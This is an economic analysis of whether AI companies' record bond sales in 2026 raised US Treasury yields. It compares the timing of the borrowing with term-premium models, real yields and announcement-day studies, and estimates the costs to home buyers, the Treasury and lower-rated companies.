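Economists divide the ten-year Treasury yield in two ways. Under the competing explanations, different parts of the yield would have risen in 2026. One division splits it into expected short-term rates and the term premium. The other splits it into the real yield and expected inflation. The real yield is measured by the yield on Treasury inflation-protected securities (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices. The gap between the TIPS yield and the yield on an ordinary Treasury of the same maturity, called breakeven inflation, is roughly the inflation rate that investors expect.

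| Explanation | Expected short-term rates | Term premium | Real yield | Breakeven inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More AI bonds | Little change | Up | Up | Little change |
| More AI investment | Up | Little change | Up | Little change |
| Higher oil prices | Up if the Fed responds | Little change | Up if the Fed responds | Up |
| Federal deficit | Little change | Up | Up | Up if investors fear inflation |

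The best support for the first and last rows comes from research on government debt. *Treasury Supply Shocks* (Bi, Phillot and Zubairy, 2026) measured how Treasury futures prices moved in the minutes around Treasury auction announcements. News of more government debt raised yields at all maturities by raising term premiums. If investors treat Amazon's bonds somewhat like Treasuries, AI borrowing should also raise term premiums. But then the two rows are almost identical, so we can't tell from a higher term premium whether Amazon's borrowing or the government's caused it.

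### Expected rates and the term premium

The San Francisco Fed's *Treasury Yield Premiums* splits yields into their components over almost exactly a year, using the Christensen and Rudebusch model that Karoui used for the spring. The Federal Reserve Board publishes another estimate of the term premium, from a model by the economists Don Kim and Jonathan Wright. That estimate rose from 0.56% on December 19, 2025, to 0.87% on November 6, 2026, according to FRED's *Term Premium on a 10 Year Zero Coupon Bond (THREEFYTP10)*.

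| Model | Period | Ten-year yield | Expected short-term rates | Term premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and Rudebusch | November 20, 2025 to November 19, 2026 | +87 basis points (4.17% to 5.04%) | +66 (3.06% to 3.72%) | +20 (1.11% to 1.31%) |
| Kim and Wright | December 19, 2025 to November 6, 2026 | About +75 | About +44 | +31 (0.56% to 0.87%) |

The yield change in the second row is approximate because it assumes that the December yield was close to November's. That fits BIS (2026), which describes US long-term yields as moving sideways that winter. Both periods start before the yield dipped to about 4% in February, so both show a smaller rise than the full percentage point since February.

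In both models, expected short-term rates account for more of the rise in yields than the term premium does. The term premium accounts for a little under a quarter of the rise in one model and about two-fifths in the other. AI bonds can explain only some of that part, because the deficit and general nervousness about inflation also contributed to it.

The models' estimates differ because each has to forecast short-term rates for ten years, and the forecast depends on how long a high rate takes to return to normal. Suppose the overnight rate is 4.5% and its normal level is 3%. If one model forecasts that the rate will stay at 4.5% for two years and then drop to 3%, the ten-year average is 3.3%. If another forecasts the drop after six years, the average is 3.9%. Subtracting these averages from a ten-year yield of 5% gives term premiums of 1.7 and 1.1 percentage points.

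The historical record isn't enough to tell which model is right. The San Francisco Fed's data begin in December 1987 and cover only a few full cycles of interest rates. Kim and Wright supplement their model with economists' survey forecasts of short-term rates. The New York Fed's model uses only yields and summarizes them with five factors instead of three. *Treasury Term Premia* (Adrian, Crump and colleagues, 2014) used it to estimate the premium back to 1961.

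The San Francisco Fed's split also has a weakness that matters for Karoui's argument. The term premium made up about a quarter of each move in yields, whatever was moving the market. It accounted for 13 of the 51 basis points he studied in the spring and 20 of the 87 over the year. On October 29, when the ten-year yield fell from 5.04% to 4.97%, it accounted for 2 of the 7, according to an earlier update from the San Francisco Fed. The model calculates expected rates and the term premium from the same three factors, so any move that shifts yields at all maturities by similar amounts will split in similar proportions. If a wave of AI bonds raised yields at all maturities, the model would probably attribute most of the rise to expectations about the Fed.

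### Short and long maturities

Comparing maturities needs no model, so it avoids most of this problem. A glut of long-term bonds should raise long-term yields the most, but short-term yields rose more. In the year to November 19, the two-year yield rose by 118 basis points, from 3.54% to 4.72%, while the ten-year yield rose by 87.

The thirty-year yield rose least. It was 5.25% in late summer, about 40 basis points higher than at the start of the year, according to TwentyFour Asset Management. The ten-year yield had risen by about 50 basis points by then. This is evidence against AI bonds as the main cause of the rise in yields, since AI companies sell so much thirty-year debt. AI borrowing might still have added to the rise in the thirty-year yield, because other factors can explain why that yield rose least. Short-term yields rise most whenever investors expect the Fed to raise its rate,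 and the Treasury's plan to buy back more of its own long bonds was holding the thirty-year yield down.

The San Francisco Fed's figures for two and ten years also show when investors expected higher short-term rates. The expected average for the next two years rose by 106 basis points, from 3.42% to 4.48%. For the ten-year average to rise by 66, the average for the remaining eight years must have gone up by about 56:

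First two years: 106 × 2 ÷ 10 ≈ 21 basis points

Next eight years: 56 × 8 ÷ 10 ≈ 45 basis points

About two-thirds of the change in expected rates is therefore for the period after November 2028. An oil shock from early 2026 should be over by then, but a lasting investment boom or persistent inflation could still be keeping rates high.

These forecasts come from the model, though, not from investors. A model in which high rates fade slowly will produce a higher forecast for 2030 whenever the Fed raises its rate. Other methods give mixed evidence on whether the neutral rate was rising even before 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Why have far forward nominal treasury rates increased so much* (2026) compares several estimates. One based on a survey of professional forecasters rose somewhat in the last two years of the data, but a well-known estimate from an economic model did not.

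### Real yields and expected inflation

Thirty-year real yields were around 3% in the summer, close to an 18-year high, according to Reuters figures in Wealth Professional's *AI just sold more bonds in eight months*. With ordinary thirty-year Treasuries at about 5.25%, that leaves:

5.25% = 3.0% real yield + 2.25% breakeven inflation

Most of the 40-basis-point rise since January must have been in real yields. If expected inflation had caused the whole rise, breakeven inflation would have started the year at about 1.85%. It is hard to believe that investors expected inflation below the Fed's 2% target for thirty years, after several years of inflation above it.

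The figures for ten-year Treasuries are similar. Nomura put the ten-year real yield at 2.40% in late August. The Treasury sold ordinary ten-year notes at 4.68% that month and at 4.83% on September 9. Subtracting Nomura's real yield from those rates gives breakeven inflation of 2.3% to 2.4%. PIMCO also found in August that the rise was mostly in real yields.

A rise in real yields fits every row of the table, including the oil row if investors trust the Fed to respond. Events at the start of the war closely matched the oil row. According to the BIS, inflation expectations edged up, and investors then expected higher central bank rates and a longer wait for American rate cuts. Yields rose as a result, and the gap between short and long yields narrowed a little. Oil and the Fed therefore explain the first days of March well, but they explain the summer and autumn less well because yields kept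 rising long after the initial shock.

### Monthly borrowing and monthly yields

If each month's AI bonds pushed yields up that month, yields should have risen most in June, when worldwide AI-related borrowing reached $115 billion. November was second, with $80 billion by the 29th, according to 金融界. The other nine months totaled $404 billion, an average of about $45 billion a month.

| Period | AI-related borrowing | Change in ten-year yield |
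|---|---|---|
| Late May to July's ten-year note auction | $115 billion in June | About +10 basis points |
| September 9 to 30 | Less than $80 billion in the month | +46 |
| October | Less than $80 billion in the month | −35 |
| November, to near the end of the month | $80 billion by the 29th | About −9 |

These changes are approximate because some yields come from auctions and others from market prices. Even so, yields changed least in the two months with the most borrowing and rose most in the weeks around the Fed's rate rise. Four periods are too few for a statistical test, but yields did not appear to follow monthly borrowing.

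*Tech Giants’ Borrowing Spree Pushes 30-Year Treasury Yields to 20-Year High*, a post by Bellwether Stocks Movement, links the thirty-year yield to $145.2 billion of US investment-grade bond sales in August, a record for that month. August looks more favorable to the supply argument, but companies had sold $175 billion by June 26, when yields were lower.

The term premium is a better thing to compare with borrowing than the whole yield. In Kim and Wright's model it was 0.65% on April 24, according to FRED. By mid-May it had reached about 0.83%, judging from Convex's *10-Year Term Premium Today*, which appears to use the same series. It then fell to 0.77% by June 12. About 27 of the 31 basis points it gained between December and early November had therefore come by the middle of May, before the record month for AI borrowing. (It may have been higher still when yields peaked in early October.)

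This timing fits better with investors anticipating the bonds than with the market struggling to absorb them as companies sold them. Analysts told Reuters that AI investment was partly behind May's sell-off in long-term Treasuries, along with inflation fears and changing expectations for the Fed. If so, investors demanded a higher premium in May for bonds that companies sold in June. But inflation fears and changing expectations for the Fed could also explain the May increase on their own.

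### Yields around the largest deals

Yields hardly moved during one of the first runs of large AI deals. Alphabet and Amazon sold $32.5 billion of bonds between October 30 and November 20, 2025. According to the San Francisco Fed, the ten-year yield was 4.16% at the start and 4.17% at the end, and the term premium also rose by 0.01 percentage points. From October 28 to November 19, 2026, the ten-year yield ended where it began, at 5.04%, although November was the second-busiest month of the year for AI borrowing.

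Other news can hide a deal's effect over three weeks, or even a single day. The ten-year yield rose by as much as 6 basis points on the day of Amazon's $37 billion sale in March, but there was also news about the war that day. Averaging many announcement days is more reliable. The AMRO economists Lu and Xia did this for 14 deals and found that the ten-year yield rose by about 3.8 basis points more on those days than on others. This difference can be divided in the same two ways as the year's rise.

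Newsroom America reports that real yields rose about 3.1 basis points more on announcement days, while breakeven inflation showed no clear difference. The term premium rose an extra 2.5 basis points. Together, these results closely match the table's row for more AI bonds.

Lu and Xia think the increase in real yields may also reflect investors' beliefs about how much investment the AI boom will need. That is possible, but more investment should also raise expected short-term rates. Only about 1.3 basis points of the rise in yields are left to attribute to expected short-term rates, which is too little to detect with 14 deals.

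The term premium made up about two-thirds of the extra rise on announcement days, compared with a quarter to two-fifths of the rise over the year. If bond deals had caused most of the year's rise, the two shares should be closer. The comparison is rough because term premium estimates vary so much between models, but it suggests that bond sales raised yields and that something else raised them more.

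Treasury yields barely rose on the days investors paid for new bonds. They should have risen more if investors had raised the money by selling Treasuries at the last moment. The timing fits hedging, or news about future borrowing, better than a shortage of cash, because banks that hedge a new bond usually sell Treasuries earlier, when they agree to buy it.

### Why companies' choice of dates matters

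Companies like to sell bonds when yields have just fallen, as nineteen did on August 10. 金融界 reports that traders had expected about $40 billion of new bonds that week, right after the third-largest week of the year to that point. Because of this timing, a chart of borrowing and yields would show heavy bond sales as yields fell, even if the sales were keeping yields higher than they would otherwise have been.

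The same habit could exaggerate the effect in a study of announcement days. If Amazon announces a deal the morning after a sharp fall in yields and yields recover part of the fall, the study counts the recovery as an effect of the deal. Companies also prefer to announce deals on calm days when share prices are rising. Investors often sell Treasuries on such days to buy riskier assets, so yields might have risen without any deal. Leaving out days with major economic news, as Lu and Xia did, doesn't remove either bias.

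Another difficulty is that investors can react to a company's spending plans months before it sells any bonds. According to the supply argument, yields depend on how much long-term debt investors hold and expect to hold, so even a large sale should barely move yields if everyone expects it. Yields should move more when a company's plans surprise investors.

One such surprise came in late October, when Meta disclosed a large increase in its spending commitments. The ten-year yield fell over the month, including by 7 basis points on October 29. This single case is weak evidence, particularly because the Fed had left its rate unchanged the day before.

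Adding up the effects of many announcements can also give implausible totals. The effects of the 14 deals in the AMRO study would total 53 basis points if they did not fade at all. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes the same problem in research on new AI models.

Earlier estimates implied that model releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term Treasury yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points. The results also depend heavily on which events are studied. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* found that yields fell by about 10 basis points around releases of closed models but rose by about 10 basis points around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AMRO result is based on only 14 bond deals, so adding or removing a few could change it noticeably.

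### Real yields in other countries

Ten-year real yields in Britain and Germany were also near their highest in more than a decade in the summer, according to Wealth Professional. Neither way of splitting the US yield can explain that, and dollar bonds from American companies are probably not the main cause. European governments were also borrowing heavily, with deficits of about 5% of GDP in France and 4% in Britain.

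Of the two AI explanations, the one based on investment fits the increases abroad better. Data center investment draws on savings worldwide, so it can raise real yields even in countries where AI companies sell few bonds. Vivek Paul, UK chief investment strategist at the BlackRock Investment Institute, described the "competition for capital" as "relatively unprecedented in recent times". But governments draw on the same savings to fund budget deficits, so higher real yields in London and Frankfurt don't show how much of the increase comes from data centers.

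## Who pays more, and whether higher rates slow AI borrowing

A rise of 10 basis points in long-term yields costs someone taking out a $400,000 mortgage about $27 a month. The standard formula for a 30-year fixed-rate loan gives the payment, where r is the annual interest rate divided by 12:

monthly payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−360)

The monthly mortgage payment is $2,718 at 7.21%, the average rate in early December, and $2,691 at 7.11%. The $27 difference assumes lenders pass on the whole rise in Treasury yields. People who already have a fixed-rate mortgage pay nothing more until they move or refinance.

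### What the government pays

The Treasury refinanced $9.1 trillion of maturing debt in fiscal year 2025 and borrowed another $1.9 trillion, according to GAO's *Federal Debt Management* (2026), a report by the office that audits the government for Congress. If the interest rate on all the refinanced debt were 10 basis points higher, the extra cost would be:

$9.1 trillion × 0.1% = $9.1 billion a year

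That is less than 1% of the government's interest bill, which was more than $970 billion that year. It also overstates what AI bonds could cost, because much of the refinanced debt is Treasury bills, whose yields follow the Fed's rate and hardly depend on how many thirty-year bonds Amazon sells. Bills have made up about 85% of what the Treasury sold over the past few years, according to Capital Economics estimates cited in *The Treasury is walking a tightrope on U.S. debt* (Ma, 2026).

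In August 2025 the U.S. Treasury sold $324 billion of notes and bonds with fixed interest payments, including $83 billion that mature in ten years or more. A year later it still expected to keep its auction sizes unchanged for several quarters, Newsquawk (2026) reports. At that pace it sells about $3.9 trillion a year, including about $1 trillion that matures in ten years or more. Both annual figures are slightly too high, because some of the longest-term sales are smaller in other months. A rate increase of ten basis points would cost the Treasury about $3.9 billion a year if it applied to the whole amount, or about $1 billion if it applied only to the debt maturing in ten years or more.

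The cost to taxpayers depends on how AI raises rates. If AI bonds raise only the term premium on long-term debt, each 10-basis-point increase costs the government about $1 billion more a year on the long-term debt it sells in a year. If AI investment leads the Fed to keep its rate higher, the government also pays more interest on Treasury bills, and the added cost is closer to $9 billion. That cost also comes sooner, since a third of federal debt comes due within a year. Ariane Curtis of Capital Economics called a sharp rise in short-term yields the biggest risk to the government's debt burden.

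These costs build up as more debt comes due. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, used a CBO tool to estimate the effect in *1% Higher Interest Rates Add $3.5 Trillion in Debt*. If all interest rates stayed 0.1 percentage points above official projections, it estimates, deficits would total $387 billion more over about ten years.

The table applies the same arithmetic to some of the estimates of how much borrowing has raised the ten-year yield.

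| Rise in yields | Where the figure comes from | New $400,000 mortgage | Interest on a year's Treasury notes and bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 basis points | AI bonds, middle case based on the Fed's purchases | $16 a month | $2.3 billion a year |
| 25 basis points | AI bonds, highest case based on the Fed's purchases | $68 a month | $9.7 billion a year |
| 30 basis points | All corporate borrowing, Bank of America | $81 a month | $11.7 billion a year |

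### Home buyers in 2026

Mortgage rates rose by much more than any of these amounts. The average 30-year rate fell to 5.98% in February, just before the war with Iran, its lowest since late 2022. It passed 7% in late September, reached 7.4% on October 15 and was 7.21% on December 3, according to The Vindicator's *Mortgage rate holds steady at 7.21%* (2026), an Associated Press report. At the December rate, a buyer borrowing $400,000 pays about $325 more a month than at the February rate. Sales of existing homes fell in October to their slowest pace in more than 16 years.

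Most of the increase in the mortgage rate came from Treasury yields. The ten-year yield rose by 107 basis points between February 23 and midday on December 3, while the mortgage rate rose by 123 from its low. AI companies' bonds account for 3 to 25 of those basis points, or $8 to $68 of the extra $325 a month, according to the estimates based on the Fed's purchases. Any effect of AI investment on the Fed's rate would be additional.

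The other 16 basis points came from a wider gap between mortgage rates and the ten-year yield. AI bonds could have contributed to this too, if investors bought them in place of mortgage bonds, as Slok suggested some might. But the gap also tends to widen when interest rates swing a lot, because homeowners can repay early when rates fall, and investors want to be paid for that risk. The comparison is also rough, since it uses a weekly average for mortgage rates but a single day's ten-year yield.

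The Associated Press attributes the rise in mortgage rates to the war, oil prices and inflation, and doesn't mention AI. Oil was a reliable guide to mortgage rates for much of 2026 but not in October and November, according to Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Jump Higher*, published on December 1. Rates had recently moved more closely with share prices, and they rose every day after shares began to recover on November 25. That could reflect an economy driven by AI investment or investors selling bonds to buy shares.

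Ordinary economic news can move mortgage rates as much in a day as AI bonds may have all year. Mortgage News Daily's *Mortgage Rates Moderately Lower After Jobs Data* reports that its daily measure fell 0.07 percentage points on December 4, after figures showed that the economy had lost 6,000 jobs in November. Forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000.

### Companies outside AI

A company with a good credit rating that isn't part of the AI boom also pays more to borrow, almost entirely because Treasury yields have risen. The ten-year Treasury yield is up about one percentage point since February, which adds about $10 million a year to the interest on a new $1 billion ten-year bond. The average investment-grade spread widened by only about 4 basis points between September 2025 and late October 2026, which would add about $400,000 a year.

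Even that small increase may come mostly from the AI companies. Hyperscalers make up nearly 5% of the main dollar index, and spreads on AI-related bonds widened by about 65 basis points:

65 × 5% ≈ 3 basis points

That leaves about 1 basis point for other companies. Brill likewise found at the end of November that heavy supply had not affected the broader market, where spreads were still in the high 70s. For these companies, AI borrowing matters only to the extent that it raised Treasury yields.

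Companies with very low ratings have fared worse. The spread on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, rose from 9.04 percentage points in early May to 12.67 on October 13, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). The average for all bonds below investment grade was 3.16 points. AI infrastructure accounts for 20% of new bonds below investment grade, up from 5% in 2025, according to 第一财经's *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (2026). Weak companies in other industries therefore face more competition for the same investors.

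It's hard to say how much of the increase AI caused. Companies rated CCC already struggle to pay their debts, and higher interest rates make that harder, whatever their cause. Ed Al-Hussainy, a portfolio manager at Columbia Threadneedle, thinks AI financing is straining the credit market at every rating, but Stephanie Link of Hightower Advisors told MarketWatch that the damage was mostly limited to the most vulnerable borrowers.

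### Whether AI companies care what they pay

How long AI borrowing can keep pressure on other borrowers depends partly on whether higher rates discourage it. Treasury Secretary Bessent thinks they don't, because the companies expect very high returns. He called the borrowing "almost yield-agnostic" and said, "They don't really care what they're paying" (Ma, *Wall Street used to worry*, 2026).

For the largest companies, the added interest from higher rates is small compared with their planned spending. One extra percentage point on the $229 billion of bonds in Brill's count costs $2.3 billion a year, while Amazon alone expects $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. A company that thinks it needs a data center to keep up with its rivals won't cancel it over a cost of that size.

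Higher interest rates also add less to the cost of short-lived equipment than to the cost of houses. If the rate on a loan rises from 6% to 7%, the payments on a 30-year mortgage rise by 11%, but the payments on a loan repaid over five years, roughly the useful life of an AI chip, rise by less than 3%. Most of the cost of owning a chip comes from having to replace it rather than from interest. Buildings and power equipment last longer, so the effect on a whole data center is somewhere in between. When AI companies and home buyers compete for the same money, home buyers will usually cut back first.

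AI companies seem to care when they borrow. Hyperscalers went almost three months without a large bond sale before Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in the autumn, according to 中金在线's *甲骨文领衔17家美企单日密集发债 华尔街拉响信贷海啸警报* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. The lull coincided with the ten-year yield's climb above 5%. It probably covered only the dollar market, because Amazon sold its first sterling bonds in September. Al-Hussainy said investors who would normally buy highly rated bonds had stepped back in September and early October, when interest rates were volatile. The companies may therefore have been waiting for buyers as much as for a lower rate.

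(Brill wrote on November 30 that Microsoft had issued no debt in 2026, which contradicts the report of a $25 billion sale. His figures may stop before it took place. If they also leave out the $10 billion of bonds that Oracle sold in early November, the hyperscalers' total for the year rises from $229 billion to $264 billion.)

Matt King, founder of the research firm Satori Insights, wrote in the summer that real yields would keep rising "until they choke off the borrowing which has been driving them", Wealth Professional reports. Ashok Bhatia, chief investment officer at the fund manager Neuberger, expects real yields of 3% to 4% to slow economic growth. He said at the time that American real yields were still below that range.

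The ten-year real yield probably came close to it in early October. If investors still expected inflation of 2.3% to 2.4%, as they did in late summer, a ten-year yield of 5.3% meant a real yield of about 3%. But yields then fell, and in November AI companies borrowed more than in any month except June. King's forecast was right about the direction of yields until October but has been wrong since, because yields stopped rising before they had halted the borrowing. The lull before Microsoft's sale suggests that high yields can delay AI bond sales, but not yet that they can prevent them.

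### CoreWeave's bonds and what lenders will accept

A borrower willing to pay any interest rate can still run out of lenders, because investors often doubt that a company offering 15% will repay. Beyond some point, a higher rate therefore attracts fewer of them. CoreWeave, a cloud company, came close to running out of lenders in October. Its credit rating is well below investment grade, and it had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

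On October 14, CoreWeave bonds sold in April with a 9.75% coupon traded at 81 cents on the dollar, a yield of more than 15%. The company's shares fell 15.5% that day. The yearly cost of insuring its debt against default had risen to 8.81% of the amount insured, from about 5.47% at the end of June. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026) reports that one of the company's bonds briefly yielded more than 16% later that week.

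Treasury yields explain only a small part of this. The yield on CoreWeave bonds sold in June rose from an initial 9.675% by more than 5 percentage points in four months, while the ten-year Treasury yield rose by less than one. The rest reflects doubts about the company and about AI. CoreWeave told MarketWatch that its backlog of orders "more than supports all of our debt obligations". If it had to refinance everything it owed in June at 15% instead of 9.7%, it would pay about $1.9 billion more in interest a year. "You can't refinance it at 15%," David Royal of the financial firm Thrivent said of such borrowers.

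The fall in CoreWeave's bonds may have made borrowing slightly cheaper for home buyers. On the morning of October 14, higher-than-expected inflation pushed the ten-year Treasury yield above 5.30%. The rise had reversed by the end of the day, apparently because worried investors moved money into Treasuries (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*). If a larger crisis hit AI companies, mortgage rates might well fall while weaker companies in every industry found it harder to borrow.

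The hyperscalers are far from CoreWeave's position, but their ratings have come under pressure. S&P cut Oracle to BBB- in July, and one more cut would take its bonds out of the investment-grade market. On October 19, S&P's Mark Habib said he saw no need for further changes to AI companies' ratings, Jones (2026) reports in *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*. Eleven days later, S&P changed its outlook for Meta from stable to negative, which means it is more likely to cut the rating, citing heavy spending and Meta's limited ability to make money from AI.

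Habib also said it was safe to assume that hyperscalers had more AI-related debt than outsiders could see, because they guarantee other companies' data centers. If lenders learn of such debts all at once, they may suddenly stop lending instead of gradually raising their rates.

In November Oracle sold $10 billion of bonds, with maturities of up to 20 years, and a similar amount of shares. Raising about half the money from shareholders helps protect Oracle's credit rating and leaves investors with less long-term debt to hold than borrowing it all would. But it gives other borrowers little relief if AI investment raises interest rates however it is funded.

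Brill expects lenders to influence how fast AI companies can build. Lenders increasingly want faster repayment, more collateral, and loans for finished data centers rather than ones still under construction. These conditions can slow a project even if its owner is willing to pay 8% interest. Bessent and Brill can therefore both be right, because Bessent is describing the companies and Brill is describing their lenders.

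### Sales in November and forecasts for 2027

Investors were still lending freely to the largest companies in November. Oracle was one of 17 companies that sold investment-grade bonds on November 2, the most in one day since September 8. Al-Hussainy attributed the rush mainly to the fall in Treasury yields since early October and to calmer markets after the Fed left its rate unchanged. Meta was planning to sell at least $20 billion of bonds in several currencies, days after S&P's warning. Alphabet returned to the euro market but had to offer a clearly higher yield than in May.

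Forecasts of AI spending have kept rising despite the higher rates. In October S&P expected six hyperscalers, including SpaceX, to invest more than $7 trillion between 2025 and 2030. By December 4 it had raised that forecast to more than $8 trillion, including over $1.4 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026). In the autumn, Goldman Sachs strategists also raised their forecast of hyperscalers' borrowing because the companies' strong finances leave them room for more debt.

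S&P expects worldwide bond sales to grow by only 2.7% in 2027, after strong growth in 2026. That slowdown would not by itself relieve the pressure on other borrowers, because even if sales stopped growing, investors would have to buy about as many new bonds as in a record year. If investors already expect those sales, yields don't have to rise further.

S&P thinks investors will have enough money for AI and other borrowers, and that bond yields will drift down as inflation falls, though not to the levels of the past 15 years. It expects weaker companies to pay more and to lose access to the market sooner. Companies in emerging markets also face higher global yields and competition for capital. Of those outside the financial sector, 13% already have fragile finances.

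Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, is less confident that AI companies can withstand current rates. He said in an interview reported in early November that AI could be the first part of the economy to get into trouble if rates stayed where they were, or went higher, for more than a quarter or two. In the same interview, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund pointed to heavy borrowing by both AI companies and the investors who buy their shares. The ten-year yield has stayed close to 5% since then, and the two quarters Zandi mentioned end in the spring of 2027.
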